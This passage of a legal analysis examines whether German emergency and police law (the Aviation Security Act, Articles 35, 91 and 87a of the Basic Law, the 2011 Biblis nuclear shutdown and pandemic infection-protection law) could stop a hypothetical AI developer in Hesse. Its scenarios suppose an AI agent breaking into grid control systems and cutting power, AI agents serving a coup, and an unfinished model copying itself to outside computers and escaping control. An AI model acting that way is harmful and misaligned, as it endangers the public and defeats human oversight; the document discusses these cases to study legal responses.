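Even after these rulings, soldiers supporting the police could not shoot down a drone, because section 14(3) was void and the rest of section 14 allowed nothing beyond warning shots.

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), the government's bill of 12 December 2025, addressed this gap. A new section 15a lets soldiers use weapons or other means, such as jammers, against unmanned aircraft to prevent an especially grave accident. The government's examples are an attack on a crowd and an attack on energy facilities that would cut off essential supplies. According to the explanatory notes, force must be the only way to avert the danger, but the section itself refers only to the general rule that soldiers must choose the mildest suitable measure and keep it proportionate.

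The bill also sped up decisions when a single Land asks for help. Previously, the defence minister had to consult the interior minister. Now the defence ministry decides alone and informs the interior ministry. It can also delegate the decision down the chain of command.

Both chambers dealt with the bill quickly. The Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026) passed without changes on 26 February and became law in March. According to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026), the governing Christian and Social Democrats voted for it together with the AfD.

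Section 15a applies regardless of who or what is steering the drone. If an AI system directed a swarm of armed drones at a power station, soldiers could now shoot them down, but they would need a different legal power to disable the servers in Hesse guiding the swarm.

### The internal emergency

An internal emergency is an imminent danger to the existence or the free democratic order of the Federation or a Land. Starski, in *Germany*, quotes the Constitutional Court's classic definition of that order as one that excludes arbitrary rule and is based on the rule of law, majority decisions, freedom and equality. A threat to public safety, even one that could kill many people, therefore qualifies only if it endangers the state itself or its democratic system.

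Under Article 91(1), the threatened Land can call in police from other Länder, staff from other authorities and the Federal Police. If the Land is unable or unwilling to fight the danger, Article 91(2) lets the federal government take command of that Land's police and of police from other Länder, and send in the Federal Police. If the danger extends beyond one Land, the federal government can also give instructions to Land governments. This is one of the few situations in which the federal government could give orders to the Frankfurt police. The Bundesrat can cancel the takeover at any time.

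Article 87a(4) is the last level. It lets the cabinet use soldiers to help the police and the Federal Police protect civilian property and fight organised insurgents who carry military weapons, but only if the conditions of Article 91(2) are met and those police forces are too weak for the task. Either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat can end the deployment. When the Bundestag debated the text in 1968, Lenz said that soldiers could be used only after all other means had failed.

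No German government has ever taken command of a Land's police under Article 91(2) or used soldiers under Article 87a(4), so no court has tested the limits of these powers. The best guide to them is what the Constitutional Court said in passing in cases about aircraft.

### Moving forces and authorising interference

Even if one of these articles applied and soldiers and police from three Länder were at the data centre, the statutory basis requirement would still apply to an order telling the company to switch off its servers. The question is whether Articles 35, 91 and 87a(4) can take the place of an act of parliament.

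Articles 35, 91 and 87a probably could not be used to stop an AI developer. Starski writes that internal emergencies change only administrative and police powers and how the Federation and the Länder share them. They create no special procedure for passing laws. They also allow only very limited additional restrictions on basic rights. Her one example is freedom of movement, and restricting that would not shut down a developer's computers.

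The Aviation Security Act is the best evidence for this view. In 2006 the First Senate treated the act's provisions on soldiers as details of how the Federation supports the Länder. The Plenary later concluded that sections 14 and 15 themselves authorised interference with people's rights. They set out what soldiers "may" do to an aircraft, and section 21 names the basic rights that the act restricts, as Article 19(1) requires. The Plenary added that soldiers could use military means against an attacking aircraft only if a federal statute authorised the interference. If Article 35 had been sufficient by itself, sections 14 and 15 and the drone amendment of 2026 would have been unnecessary.

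The Plenary also held that Article 35 does not allow the Federation to legislate on these powers. The act was valid because air transport is a federal subject, and the right to legislate on a subject includes the safety rules that necessarily belong to it. A federal act on AI emergencies would likewise need to fall under a federal subject, probably economic affairs.

Opinions differ on which statute would govern deployed forces. At a 1967 hearing, some speakers assumed that soldiers would act under the police law of the Land, while others thought federal law could apply too. Gaier believed that Land police law bound soldiers in disasters. His view would benefit the company, because soldiers could then do no more to it than the Hessian police could. But on either view, a statute has to permit the order.

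#### Arguments for a wider reading

Article 87a(4) offers some support for a wider reading, because it mentions fighting insurgents armed with military weapons. The court accepts that soldiers may then use more than police equipment. Ordinary police laws are not written for battles, so one could argue that the constitution itself authorises the necessary force. Even if that is correct, it covers force against armed fighters, which is very different from ordering a GmbH to stop a computation.

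The government might also claim an unwritten emergency power. The Plenary rejected one for Article 35(3), where the text is clear and resulted from a long political dispute, but it expressly left the general question open. It also mentioned earlier decisions in which the court had let the government act provisionally without parliament because the Basic Law did not say who decides. The best-known example, from 1994, concerns sending soldiers abroad when there is no time to wait for the Bundestag. A government lawyer could argue that a runaway AI system is also an emergency the Basic Law does not regulate. However, those cases were about which state body decides first, and they did not allow the government to restrict a private company's rights without a statute.

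The state's duty to protect life probably cannot replace a statute. The duty, which the court derives from the right to life and from human dignity, obliges the state to defend people against attacks by others. But the Plenary refused to let it override the rules on who may deploy soldiers. The duty is more convincing as an argument that parliament ought to pass a statute.

Depenheuer's view that Article 80a also covers internal emergencies would not fill the gap either, because it would release only the securing laws.

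A minister might act anyway. In September 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said that he would order a hijacked plane shot down despite the judgment and rely on an emergency that stood above the law. Criminal lawyers debate whether such a plea could save an official from punishment. The plea would not make an order against the example company valid, and the company could still ask a court to suspend it.

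### A blackout under way

Suppose an agent built on the example company's model has broken into the control systems of several grid operators and keeps shutting down substations. Much of southern Germany has had no electricity for a day, hospitals have almost run out of generator fuel, and the water supply is starting to fail.

This is an especially grave accident because it closely matches the First Senate's example of a power failure and its scale is catastrophic. The court's definition includes both wrongdoing and technical faults, so officials would not have to establish whether a customer had told the agent to attack the grid or the agent had gone wrong by itself. If investigators had found the agent in the control systems the evening before, with clear signs that it was about to cut the power, officials would not have had to wait for the outage before acting.

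Under Article 35, the cabinet could send soldiers with generators, fuel and drinking water, and order unaffected Länder to lend police officers to the cities without power. Military computer specialists could help the grid operators remove the agent from their systems, which would hardly count as a deployment if the operators agreed.

To stop the agent at its source, officials would want the company to block the customer's access or take the whole model offline. Most managers would probably do so voluntarily, in which case nobody would need a legal power. If they refused, the Hessian police would have to rely on police law, which requires only a danger, and a danger would plainly exist. Soldiers could help seal off the building, adding manpower and perhaps expertise, but they would bring no authority that the police lacked.

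The federal government would face more difficulty if the government of Hesse did not want to act, perhaps because it believed the company's assurance that its model was not responsible. Article 35(3) allows federal forces to support the police but does not provide for taking command of them. To take command, the federal government would have to invoke Article 91(2) and claim that the blackout endangered the existence of the state. That claim would be an exaggeration after one day, but it might be true after two weeks, with ministries unable to function and public order collapsing.

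### An AI-assisted coup attempt

In December 2022 about 3,000 police officers carried out raids across Germany and arrested 25 people suspected of planning to storm the Bundestag and overthrow the government. The federal prosecutor led the case under ordinary criminal procedure, and nobody invoked Article 91. Prosecutors would probably handle most plots the same way, including one planned with the help of AI.

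In a more dangerous version, a few executives of the example company and several senior officials in Hesse build AI agents that obey only them, replacing the many accomplices that a coup normally needs. The agents lock ministers out of government networks, send forged orders to police stations and spread fake broadcasts in the chancellor's voice. The danger to the democratic order is imminent, so this is an internal emergency.

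Because members of the Hessian administration belong to the plot, the federal government could treat the Land as unable or unwilling to respond. It could then take command of the Hessian police under Article 91(2) and bring in officers from elsewhere. The rules on command would help a great deal here, since the main difficulty in a coup is often establishing whose orders count. But the officers would need to be able to tell the government's real orders from the forged ones.

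The army's role would be limited. Soldiers could guard the Bundestag, broadcasters and power stations if the police were overwhelmed. But they may fight only organised insurgents armed with military weapons, and a few people using computers do not fit that description well. A court might accept malicious software as a military weapon if it causes physical destruction. Forged emails and fake videos would be much harder to classify that way. The legal case for using soldiers to fight would be stronger if the conspirators sent armed drones.

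Investigators would take control of the servers under the same laws as in 2022. The Code of Criminal Procedure allows them to seize evidence with a judge's order, or without one if there is no time to get it. High treason requires force or the threat of force, so a bloodless digital takeover might not qualify, but breaking into government networks would still be a crime. The example company would lose its machines because its executives were suspects. The emergency articles would only ensure that enough loyal officers were available to remove the machines.

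All of this assumes that the federal government is not involved. If the conspirators controlled the cabinet, Article 91(2) would let them take command of the police in every Land they declared unable or unwilling to cope. The Bundesrat could revoke the takeover, if its members could still meet and communicate. Article 20(4), also added in 1968, gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy exists. An engineer who cut the power to the conspirators' servers could perhaps invoke it, although no emergency article expressly authorises the government to do the same.

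### A training run that has harmed nobody

Finally, suppose the example company is halfway through a training run. Two of its researchers have told the government that the finished model might escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Their colleagues think they are mistaken, and so far nothing has happened.

Article 35 does not apply, because no accident has begun. The government could compare the training run to a hijacked aircraft that has not yet reached its target, but the aircraft would reach it within minutes without further decisions by anyone else. The training run would lead to a catastrophe only if it succeeded, the model acquired the feared abilities, the company's tests missed them, and the safeguards failed. Each of these steps is uncertain, and even someone who considered each one likely would struggle to say that a catastrophe would occur soon and in all probability.

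That could change during the run if the unfinished model began copying itself to outside computers and interfering with hospital systems. A catastrophe might then already be under way, and the case would resemble the blackout.

Article 91 applies only if the danger is imminent, and a disputed warning about an unfinished model falls well short of that. The danger itself would be serious enough, since a model that could kill most of the population would certainly endanger the existence of the Federation. The text does not require the danger to come from people with political aims, although the Plenary described Articles 91 and 87a(4) as the rules for unrest caused by non-state aggressors.

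If the evidence became strong enough, Article 91(2) would matter mainly in a conflict between the federal government and Hesse. The Hessian government might hesitate to act against a large employer and taxpayer. The federal government could then take over the Frankfurt police and tell them to use their existing powers under Hessian law, but it could not give them new ones.

Until then, the government can only prepare. It explained in its drone bill that the armed forces do not normally keep units ready for disasters at home but have done so for major events with a particular risk, such as summits. Such preparations are lawful even before an accident is imminent. Officials worried about the training run could therefore put medical teams, generators and military computer specialists on standby near Frankfurt while the company kept training its model.

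## The nuclear shutdown order of March 2011

In March 2011, Germany took its oldest nuclear reactors off the grid within days of the accident at Fukushima in Japan. The government used the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, a specialised statute that expressly allows it to stop a reactor. No minister invoked the emergency articles. The energy company RWE obeyed the order against its plant at Biblis in Hesse, then sued and won. It matters why officials lost, because they had much better legal tools against RWE than they would have against the example company.

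### Licences and residual risk

Under the Atomic Energy Act, an operator needs a licence to build and run a reactor. Section 7(2) requires the applicant to take "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology" (*Kalkar Case 1*, translated in Kommers 1997). Once the reactor is running, Land officials supervise it on the Federation's behalf.

Section 19(3) lets these officials order the operator to end a condition that breaches the act or the licence, or one that may endanger life, health or property through ionising radiation. Their powers include stopping the plant provisionally. They must revoke the licence before they can close the plant permanently, and revocation can oblige the state to pay compensation, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain in *Anordnung der vorübergehenden und endgültigen Einstellung des Betriebs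 von Kernkraftwerken* (2011).

In 1978 the Constitutional Court ruled on how safe a licensed reactor has to be. The case concerned a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar near the Dutch border. The authorities had granted a first construction permit in December 1972, and a neighbour had sued. The administrative court hearing his case doubted that parliament had properly approved the technology.

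The Constitutional Court treated the choice for or against the peaceful use of nuclear energy as an essential matter that parliament must decide itself. Parliament had made that choice in 1959 and did not need to pass a separate act for fast breeders, but it might have to reconsider if later developments undermined its decision. The court also accepted the open wording of section 7(2), since a fixed list of precautions would soon be out of date.

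The court did not require absolute safety. A legislature that had to exclude every possible threat to basic rights would have to ban almost all technology. In the passage that the pro-nuclear group Nuklearia quotes in *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), the court set the threshold at "practical reason". Uncertainties beyond that threshold, which lawyers call residual risk (Restrisiko), are inescapable, and all citizens have to bear them.

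Residual risk is what remains after the operator has dealt with every danger and with every risk that science can identify. The authority that grants a licence accepts this risk, so it is hard for a supervisor to cite it later as a reason for stopping the plant.

### From a political promise to a legal basis

The earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on Friday, 11 March 2011. The next day the nuclear supervisors in Hesse met the Land's geologists and concluded that the Biblis nuclear plant needed no new measures. Engineers had already improved its earthquake protection, and its site on the Rhine was not considered at risk from a tsunami. The Hessian environment minister, Lucia Puttrich, said publicly that the plant was safe. This account comes from the Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of a parliamentary inquiry that questioned Chancellor Angela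 Merkel and most of the officials involved.

On Monday Merkel announced a three-month "moratorium" on a law that parliament had passed only months earlier to extend the working lives of all German reactors. A chancellor cannot suspend a statute, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2011) recorded confusion over whether she meant to do that or to use the supervisors' powers under section 19(3). Even if the law had been suspended, every reactor except Neckarwestheim 1 could have kept running throughout the three months, because the old law let each reactor produce a fixed amount of electricity and only Neckarwestheim 1 had used up its share.

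By Tuesday the government had settled on section 19(3). Gerald Hennenhöfer, who headed the nuclear safety department at the federal environment ministry, had suggested it around midday on Monday and offered no alternative. His minister, Norbert Röttgen, later told the inquiry that "moratorium" was a political term and that section 19(3) was the legal instrument. The ministry chose the seven oldest reactors because their designs dated from the 1970s and might rest on outdated assumptions. An eighth reactor, Krümmel, was already offline, according to Power Magazine.

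Nobody seriously considered a new law. Merkel could not remember any discussion of one and said that, in the mood of those days, everyone wanted to act sooner than in eight weeks. Her chief of staff, Ronald Pofalla, thought that even a fast bill would have taken several weeks. Röttgen argued that the state could not wait for parliament if the safety assumptions behind the old reactors might be wrong, and that stopping individual plants was a classic task for the authorities.

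Röttgen's argument is sound if there was a danger. But Merkel told the inquiry that events in Japan did not carry over directly to German plants. The main change was in how much risk she and the public were willing to accept, and under the Kalkar decision that is a matter for parliament.

### The order against Biblis

On Wednesday, 16 March, Hennenhöfer sent the Länder a letter with the reasons they were to give. He wrote that the safety of German reactors had been undisputed until then and rested on compliance with the law and the licences. But the disaster in Japan had shown that events could go beyond the scenarios previously considered. He argued that in nuclear law a suspicion of danger exists as soon as justified uncertainties mean that harm cannot be completely excluded. The question was especially pressing for older plants, he wrote, so shutting them down during a safety review was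 an expression of "utmost precaution". He also cited the wrong sentence of section 19(3), and nobody at the ministry corrected the mistake.

His definition of suspicion was the main weakness. A risk of harm that cannot be completely excluded is very close to what the Constitutional Court had called residual risk, and every reactor always carries it. If it were enough to justify a shutdown, supervisors could stop any plant at any time.

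Guntram Finke, the head of the nuclear department in Hesse, told Puttrich that he would rather not sign the order. Siegfried de Witt, a lawyer who advised the ministry, found neither a danger nor a suspicion of one at Biblis and considered the order unlawful. He still advised the officials to issue it, because he read the letter as a federal instruction. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 1990, in another dispute about Kalkar, that a Land must carry out such an instruction even if it believes its content is unlawful. Röttgen later denied giving an instruction and said that any Land could have refused.

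The department's first draft shows that the officials had few reasons to give for the order. Where it had to explain why a shutdown was proportionate, the draft reads "because", followed by dots and a question mark. The finished order largely repeated the federal reasons and added no technical argument of its own. On Friday, 18 March, the ministry told RWE to stop Biblis A for three months and not to restart Biblis B, which was down for maintenance.

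Hesse issued the order without a hearing. Under section 28 of the Hessian Administrative Procedure Act, an authority normally has to let a company comment on the relevant facts before issuing an order against it. Finke had wanted to send RWE the federal letter as soon as it arrived, but Puttrich's office told him not to because the matter was urgent. The reason given in the order was that RWE already knew the essentials and had commented on them in the press.

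A hearing need not have caused any delay. Gerrit Niehaus's unit at the federal ministry was responsible for such orders, but Hennenhöfer had bypassed him. Niehaus had planned to give the operators until noon on Friday to reply, and he thought officials could have dealt with the replies within hours. Finke was more pessimistic about the timing, and he told the inquiry that the ministry would have issued the same order whatever RWE said.

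### A missing hearing and a missing danger

RWE sued on 1 April. The ministry had not ordered immediate enforcement, so the lawsuit suspended the order. RWE could then have restarted Biblis A but chose not to. When the three months ended on 18 June, RWE asked the court to declare that the order had been unlawful, a ruling it needed for a damages claim.

The Hessian Higher Administrative Court in Kassel ruled the order unlawful on 27 February 2013, on two independent grounds. Procedurally, the ministry had not given RWE a hearing before issuing the order, and it did not make up for this after RWE sued, although it could have. On the substance, the court held that the conditions of section 19(3) were not met, that the ministry had not exercised its discretion properly, and that a three-month shutdown was disproportionate.

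The Öko-Institut (2011), a research institute critical of nuclear power, had already concluded that the orders were probably unlawful because no authority had properly assessed whether any of the seven reactors was dangerous. In its view, pointing out that a suspicion of danger would suffice was not enough. The industry outlet World Nuclear News similarly complains in *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* that the government acted without independent advice on the plants' safety. The government's expert panel, the Reactor Safety Commission, was to examine the plants only after the shutdown.

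Hennenhöfer's defence is reasonable up to a point. In the first days nobody in Germany knew what had failed in Japan, and he could not rule out that engineers everywhere had been calculating earthquake loads incorrectly. That uncertainty is a good reason for an urgent review, and perhaps for switching off a reactor for a few days. It is a much weaker reason for a fixed three-month shutdown, or for treating seven different plants alike because of their age.

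On 20 December 2013 the Federal Administrative Court refused Hesse leave to appeal because the missing hearing alone made the order unlawful. It did not examine the Kassel court's other ground, the finding on danger. Since the highest administrative court has not confirmed that finding, a future government could ask other judges to take a broader view of suspicion.

The procedural mistake is easy to avoid. Officials who wanted to stop the example company's training run could email its managers and give them until noon the next day to reply. They may skip the hearing if immediate action is necessary, for instance because the company is going to publish the model within the hour. This exception would have been hard to justify at Biblis, at least for Biblis B, which RWE had planned to keep offline until late May anyway.

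A subtler problem is that an authority with discretion under a statute must use it, and Hesse did not. The Hessian finance minister, Thomas Schäfer, had wanted the order to show that the Land was following the Federation, so that the Federation would bear any liability. He told the inquiry that if Hesse had used its own discretion, it would have risked having to pay. An official who merely copied out a chancellor's televised announcement that a model had to go offline would make the same mistake.

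### What the shutdown cost

In August 2014 RWE sued Hesse and the Federation for about €235 million. Other operators brought similar claims. In 2016 regional courts in Bonn and Hanover rejected those of EnBW and E.ON, mainly because neither company had challenged the orders in 2011, when a lawsuit would have let them keep their reactors running. RWE had challenged its order in time but had left Biblis A switched off anyway. It never won damages, and when the operators handed responsibility for storing nuclear waste to the state in 2017, they gave up most of their pending lawsuits, apparently including this one.

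Much larger sums depended on the law parliament passed in summer 2011, which cancelled the lifetime extension and, for the first time, set a closing date for every reactor. RWE never restarted Biblis A after the moratorium, and the reactor's permission to produce power lapsed under the new law (Wieland, *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende*, 2014). Three operators filed constitutional complaints. According to the solar energy association DGS, they had hoped for roughly €19 billion (*Der Atomausstieg ist verfassungskonform und lässt an den Kohleausstieg denken*, 2016).

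The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of the law. The judges accepted that Fukushima had revealed nothing new about the dangers of German reactors, but held that this did not matter. Parliament may decide whether to allow a high-risk technology according to how far society accepts it, and may respond to greater public fear or a lower tolerance for risk, even if it allowed the technology only months earlier. The Basic Law also imposes no separate duty on parliament to investigate the facts or give reasons for a statute. Parliament could therefore order a permanent phase-out because of the same change of mind that had not been enough to support the three-month order.

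The operators argued that the state had expropriated them and so had to pay compensation. The court disagreed because expropriation requires the state to take property for itself or someone else. A law that only restricts the use of property does not qualify, even if it leaves the property almost worthless. The court also held that a licence is not property.

But a restriction must still be proportionate, and sometimes it is proportionate only if parliament offers compensation or a transition period. The operators received nothing for most of what they lost when the extension of about twelve years of production per plant was cancelled. Parliament had granted the extension for political reasons, the operators had given nothing in return, and it had been in force for only a few months. The court did require compensation where RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall could no longer use up substantial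 parts of the electricity allowances they had held since 2002, and where some operators had invested because they trusted the 2010 extension.

The environment minister, Barbara Hendricks, said that day that "the companies' billion-euro claims are off the table" (Bundesumweltministerium, *Hendricks*, 2016), but this was premature. Parliament passed compensation rules in 2018, but in September 2020 the Constitutional Court found them defective too and told parliament to replace them soon, according to a summary by the Deutscher Bundestag. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay the four operators about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion for Vattenfall and €880 million for RWE. In return, the operators ended their remaining lawsuits, including Vattenfall's international arbitration case.

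Under these rules, a statutory ban on the example company's model would cost the state fairly little. A law forbidding the company to finish or sell the model would not be expropriation, and a duty to delete it probably would not be either, since the state would acquire nothing. The government would have to compensate the company if it took the model for its own use. When judges decide whether a mere restriction requires compensation, they also consider how far the owner is responsible for the problem, and a developer that built a dangerous model would be largely responsible. Its best claim would be for money invested in reliance on a specific legal promise, but German law has never guaranteed AI developers a fixed number of years of operation.

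The court also rejected the argument that closing German reactors was pointless while other countries ran reactors near the border. The law only had to reduce the risk at home, so the example company could not defeat a ban merely by showing that its competitors abroad would carry on.

The court also let Vattenfall rely on the right to property even though the Swedish state owned it. The court described this as an exception based on the Basic Law's openness towards European law. If a government outside the EU owned the example company's foreign parent, it would be uncertain whether the example company could bring a constitutional complaint.

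### An AI developer is not a reactor operator

RWE needed a licence, answered to a specialised supervisor and was subject to a statute with a shutdown clause, Section 19(3). The example company needs no licence to train a model. It does have supervisors under the EU AI Act and the KI-MIG, the German act of July 2026 that implements it, and they have some powers to restrict AI products or take them off the market. Section 19(3) cannot be used against the company, because a model emits no ionising radiation.

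A reactor operator must show that it has taken every necessary precaution before it may begin. The example company needs no license, so the burden of proof falls on officials, who must show that there is a danger if they want to stop it. However, RWE could point out that the state had approved its plant and that the state's own experts had called it safe six days before the order. No authority has ever approved the example company's training run, so officials would not have to contradict themselves to stop it.

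The company might still argue that the public has to accept whatever residual risk its model poses. This is a weak reading of Kalkar, where parliament had chosen the technology and experts could say which precautions it needed. Parliament has made no comparable decision to accept the dangers of highly capable AI, and researchers disagree about what precautions would be adequate. But even if this argument failed, that would not give officials a power to act.

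Suppose a laboratory in another country lost control of a model that then paralysed hospitals there. German ministers would want to stop the training run in Hesse within days, and they would say, as Hennenhöfer did, that nobody yet knew what had gone wrong. The Kassel court's standard would require evidence about the example company in particular, such as evidence that it used the same training method or that its tests would have missed the same fault. The ministers could ask the company about these points in the hearing.

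They would also find it harder to coordinate. In 2011 the federal ministry got four Länder to act with a single letter, but it cannot instruct the Hessian police.

Biblis A stayed offline between the shutdown order and the new law largely because RWE cooperated. The order expired on 18 June 2011 and the law took effect on 6 August, so for seven weeks no order kept the reactor shut. RWE had planned to start a long overhaul of the reactor in June, and it could not have moved the plant to another country, whereas the example company could move its half-trained model.

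## The pandemic: closures under the Infection Protection Act

In March 2020 German officials closed restaurants, theatres, gyms, schools and most shops within about two weeks. They could close a restaurant without showing that it in particular was dangerous, whereas Hesse had lost the Biblis case partly because it could not show this about one reactor. Officials relied on the Infection Protection Act (Infektionsschutzgesetz), in force since 2001. For most of the first year they used a general clause whose drafters had much smaller outbreaks in mind, and the courts largely accepted this. Anyone who wanted to stop the example company under existing law would probably cite the pandemic as a precedent.

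### Why nobody declared an emergency

No emergency article of the Basic Law suited the pandemic. The virus was neither an armed attack nor a threat to the existence of the state, and treating it as a natural disaster under Article 35 would only have brought in extra staff, police and soldiers. Soldiers did help local health offices trace infections, but as ordinary assistance between authorities.

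Thielbörger (2020), in *COVID-19 und das Grundgesetz*, argued in the first weeks of the pandemic that the constitution was badly prepared for it. The federal government cannot tell Land governments how to fight a disaster. The Basic Law has no provision to keep parliament working if its members fall ill, because the Joint Committee exists only for war. It also sets no rules for when, or for how long, the state may restrict basic rights more than usual.

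The Bundestag eased the second problem by lowering its quorum from half of its members to a quarter, then from 355 to 178. Proposals for an emergency parliament for epidemics failed. A year later Krings (2021), a junior minister at the interior ministry, defended the government's record in *Kritik ist kein Selbstzweck* and reported that the Bundestag had not missed a single week of sittings.

The first problem hardly arose, since the Federation and the Länder agreed on the main measures in March. Thielbörger warned that a Land government might refuse to cooperate in the next crisis. Such a refusal seems more likely with AI, because the virus threatened every Land, whereas closing a data centre in Hesse would mostly protect people elsewhere.

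On basic rights, Thielbörger wanted the Basic Law to define a state of exception with a high threshold and a clear end. He feared that the standard for proportionality would otherwise shift without anyone deciding that it should. Jestaedt (2021), in *Kritik ja, Verfassungskrise nein*, was glad that the Basic Law has no such state. In his view, the ordinary rights apply in full during a crisis, and Germany had managed well after the attacks of 11 September 2001 with ordinary statutes, hardly any of which survived constitutional review intact.

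### A clause for measles outbreaks

The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur Verhütung und Bekämpfung von Infektionskrankheiten beim Menschen* (2000), in the official text as amended to July 2023, still contains the clause in section 28(1). Under it, an authority that finds people who have a transmissible disease, or may have caught one, takes "the necessary protective measures" for as long as needed to stop the disease spreading. The authority is usually a local office, and its individual orders are immediately enforceable. Section 32 lets Land governments issue the same commands and bans as ordinances, which bind everybody in the Land.

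Section 28(1) also gives examples, such as banning gatherings and closing swimming baths, schools and nurseries, but it does not mention restaurants, hotels or shops. The Land governments closed those under the general clause, as "necessary protective measures". According to a Bundestag research paper, many of the early ordinances rested on that clause.

Some case law supported them. In 2012 the Federal Administrative Court had considered an order that kept pupils out of school because they might have caught an infection. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages' *§ 28 Infektionsschutzgesetz als Rechtsgrundlage für Schutzmaßnahmen bei übertragbaren Krankheiten*, the court held that the clause also allows measures against people who are neither ill nor suspected of being infected. But the case concerned a school outbreak, so it was of little help in deciding whether a government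 could close every restaurant in a Land for weeks.

Many constitutional lawyers thought the Infection Protection Act could not justify a general lockdown. Anika Klafki, a public law specialist in Jena, argued in March 2020 that the act did not permit a general curfew. One sentence in section 28 did let officials order people to stay where they were, but only until the authorities had carried out the necessary protective measures. Thielbörger drew the same conclusion from that wording, which fits holding passengers on a train until a doctor arrives much better than confining a whole country until there is a vaccine. Kingreen (2021), in *Der demokratische Rechtsstaat in der Corona-Pandemie*, describes the old powers as designed for measles in nurseries and contaminated village ponds. They depended on officials being able to attribute a danger to somebody, and in a pandemic nobody could tell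 which healthy person or which café was the problem.

### How parliament caught up

The Bundestag passed a first amendment on 25 March 2020, days after the first drafts. The Bundesrat approved it on 27 March, and it took effect the next day. The amendment deleted the words that had limited stay-put orders to short periods. It also added section 5, which lets the Bundestag find that there is an "epidemic situation of national significance". The Bundestag made this finding for the first time that same week and kept extending it until it lapsed in November 2021.

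The finding allowed the federal health minister to issue ordinances without the Bundesrat's consent to secure supplies of medicines, masks and tests, and to allow exceptions to a number of health statutes. The 2023 text also covers opening, converting or closing factories that make such goods, in return for compensation. Closing restaurants remained a matter for the Länder.

The act did not originally define an epidemic situation. It now requires a serious danger to public health throughout Germany. The reason must be either that the World Health Organization has declared an international emergency and the disease threatens to enter the country, or that a dangerous disease is spreading fast across several Länder or is about to. Under a rule in force since March 2021, a finding that such a situation exists lapses after three months unless the Bundestag renews it.

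For eight months the Länder kept closing businesses under the general clause. In October 2020 the president of the Bundestag wrote to its members and asked for a more active role for parliament. Soon afterwards Bavaria's highest administrative court expressed "considerable doubts" that the clause could still support closing restaurants and hotels.

On 18 November both chambers passed section 28a, a list of permitted measures against Covid-19 that grew to eighteen items. It includes distancing rules, masks and the closure of businesses. It also allows officials to impose curfews, ban demonstrations or religious services, or stop relatives from visiting care homes, but only if the spread of the disease would otherwise be very hard to contain. Each ordinance needs published reasons and normally expires after four weeks.

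By then the chancellor and the heads of the Land governments were settling policy in joint conferences, and they held fourteen between late September 2020 and 22 March 2021. At the last one, they decided during the night to make Maundy Thursday of the following week a day off, apparently without checking whether they had the power to do so. The system broke down after that, and Parliament responded with section 28b, part of the Bundestag's *Viertes Gesetz zum Schutz der Bevölkerung* (2021) of 22 April.

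Section 28b restricted people directly, so no official had to issue an order. If a district's seven-day total of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 inhabitants for three days in a row, a household could meet only one other person, and residents had to stay at home from ten in the evening. Above 165, schools stopped teaching in person. The restrictions expired on 30 June 2021.

### Had parliament given its power away?

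Kingreen considers the minister's powers under section 5(2) a breach of Article 80, and he cites many colleagues who agree. The section let the minister depart from well over 1,000 provisions of health law without specifying which ones or under what conditions. Kingreen also finds it puzzling that the Bundestag thought these powers necessary, because it had just passed a statute within days. The ministry was then slow to issue most of the ordinances.

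Some critics compared section 5 to Article 48 of the Weimar constitution or even to the Enabling Act of 1933. Jestaedt and Krings both reject this. Jestaedt points out that the minister could neither suspend basic rights nor send in soldiers, and that he kept his powers only as long as the Bundestag upheld its finding. This refutes the comparison with Weimar but not Kingreen's argument, because the test under Article 80 is how precisely parliament has defined a power, and parliament's ability to withdraw a vague power does not make it precise. Jestaedt concedes that the question about Article 80 is fair.

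Kingreen also criticised section 28a. He argues that Parliament had mostly written down what the Länder were already doing, without saying how bad the situation had to be before officials could use each measure. He also finds it odd that the Bundestag had to vote repeatedly that its own statute could be applied, because a sufficiently precise statute would not need such a vote and a vote would not make a vague one clearer.

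He also makes the more practical complaint that the conferences excluded the opposition and heard mainly from a few virologists and epidemiologists, which he thinks led participants to underestimate the harm to children. German schools stayed closed to normal teaching for more than twice as long as schools in France or Switzerland. A government that had to decide quickly about an AI model would be similarly tempted to consult a handful of specialists, several of whom might work for the developer's competitors.

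Section 28b involved parliament again, but in a way the critics had not wanted. The curfew applied on the island of Heligoland, which had no infections, because it belongs to a mainland district that had many. Since the restrictions came directly from the statute, people could challenge them only by constitutional complaint and no longer in the administrative courts, which in Kingreen's view had worked well.

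If parliament banned large training runs directly, the example company would have no order to challenge, so it could probably not make the urgent application under section 80(5) that it could otherwise make within hours.

### What the courts decided

According to Krings, the administrative courts had dealt with more than 6,000 cases about pandemic measures by spring 2021 and had upheld the measures in the great majority of them. Jestaedt explains that judges held back because they had no better information than the ministries, so in urgent proceedings they could only check whether an assessment was plausible. A judge who had to decide within days whether an AI model was dangerous would be in the same position.

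The Federal Administrative Court issued the leading judgments on the general clause on 22 November 2022, in cases from Saxony and Bavaria. It upheld Saxony's ordinance of April 2020, which had limited contacts and closed restaurants and sports facilities, and found that the general clause was a sufficient legal basis at that time. The clause exists because parliament cannot list in advance every measure that an unknown disease may require. In May 2023 the court took the same view of closures in November 2020, so the clause had served as a temporary legal basis for most of a year.

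Bavaria's ordinance of March 2020 let people leave home only for a good reason, which included exercise but not sitting alone on a park bench with a book. The court held that this was disproportionate, because a limit on contacts would have been milder and Bavaria had not plausibly explained what the stricter rule added.

The Constitutional Court had already ruled on section 28b on 19 November 2021. It upheld the contact limits and the night curfew, but said comprehensive curfews are an option only in an extremely dangerous situation. Where scientific knowledge is uncertain, parliament may make its own assessment if it has a sound basis, and the judges examine only whether that assessment is tenable. The restrictions were also easier to justify because they applied only in districts with many infections and ended after about ten weeks. Kingreen had objected that Article 104 allows restrictions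 of personal liberty only "on the basis of" a statute, so an official has to look at the individual case. The court disagreed and let the statute restrict liberty directly.

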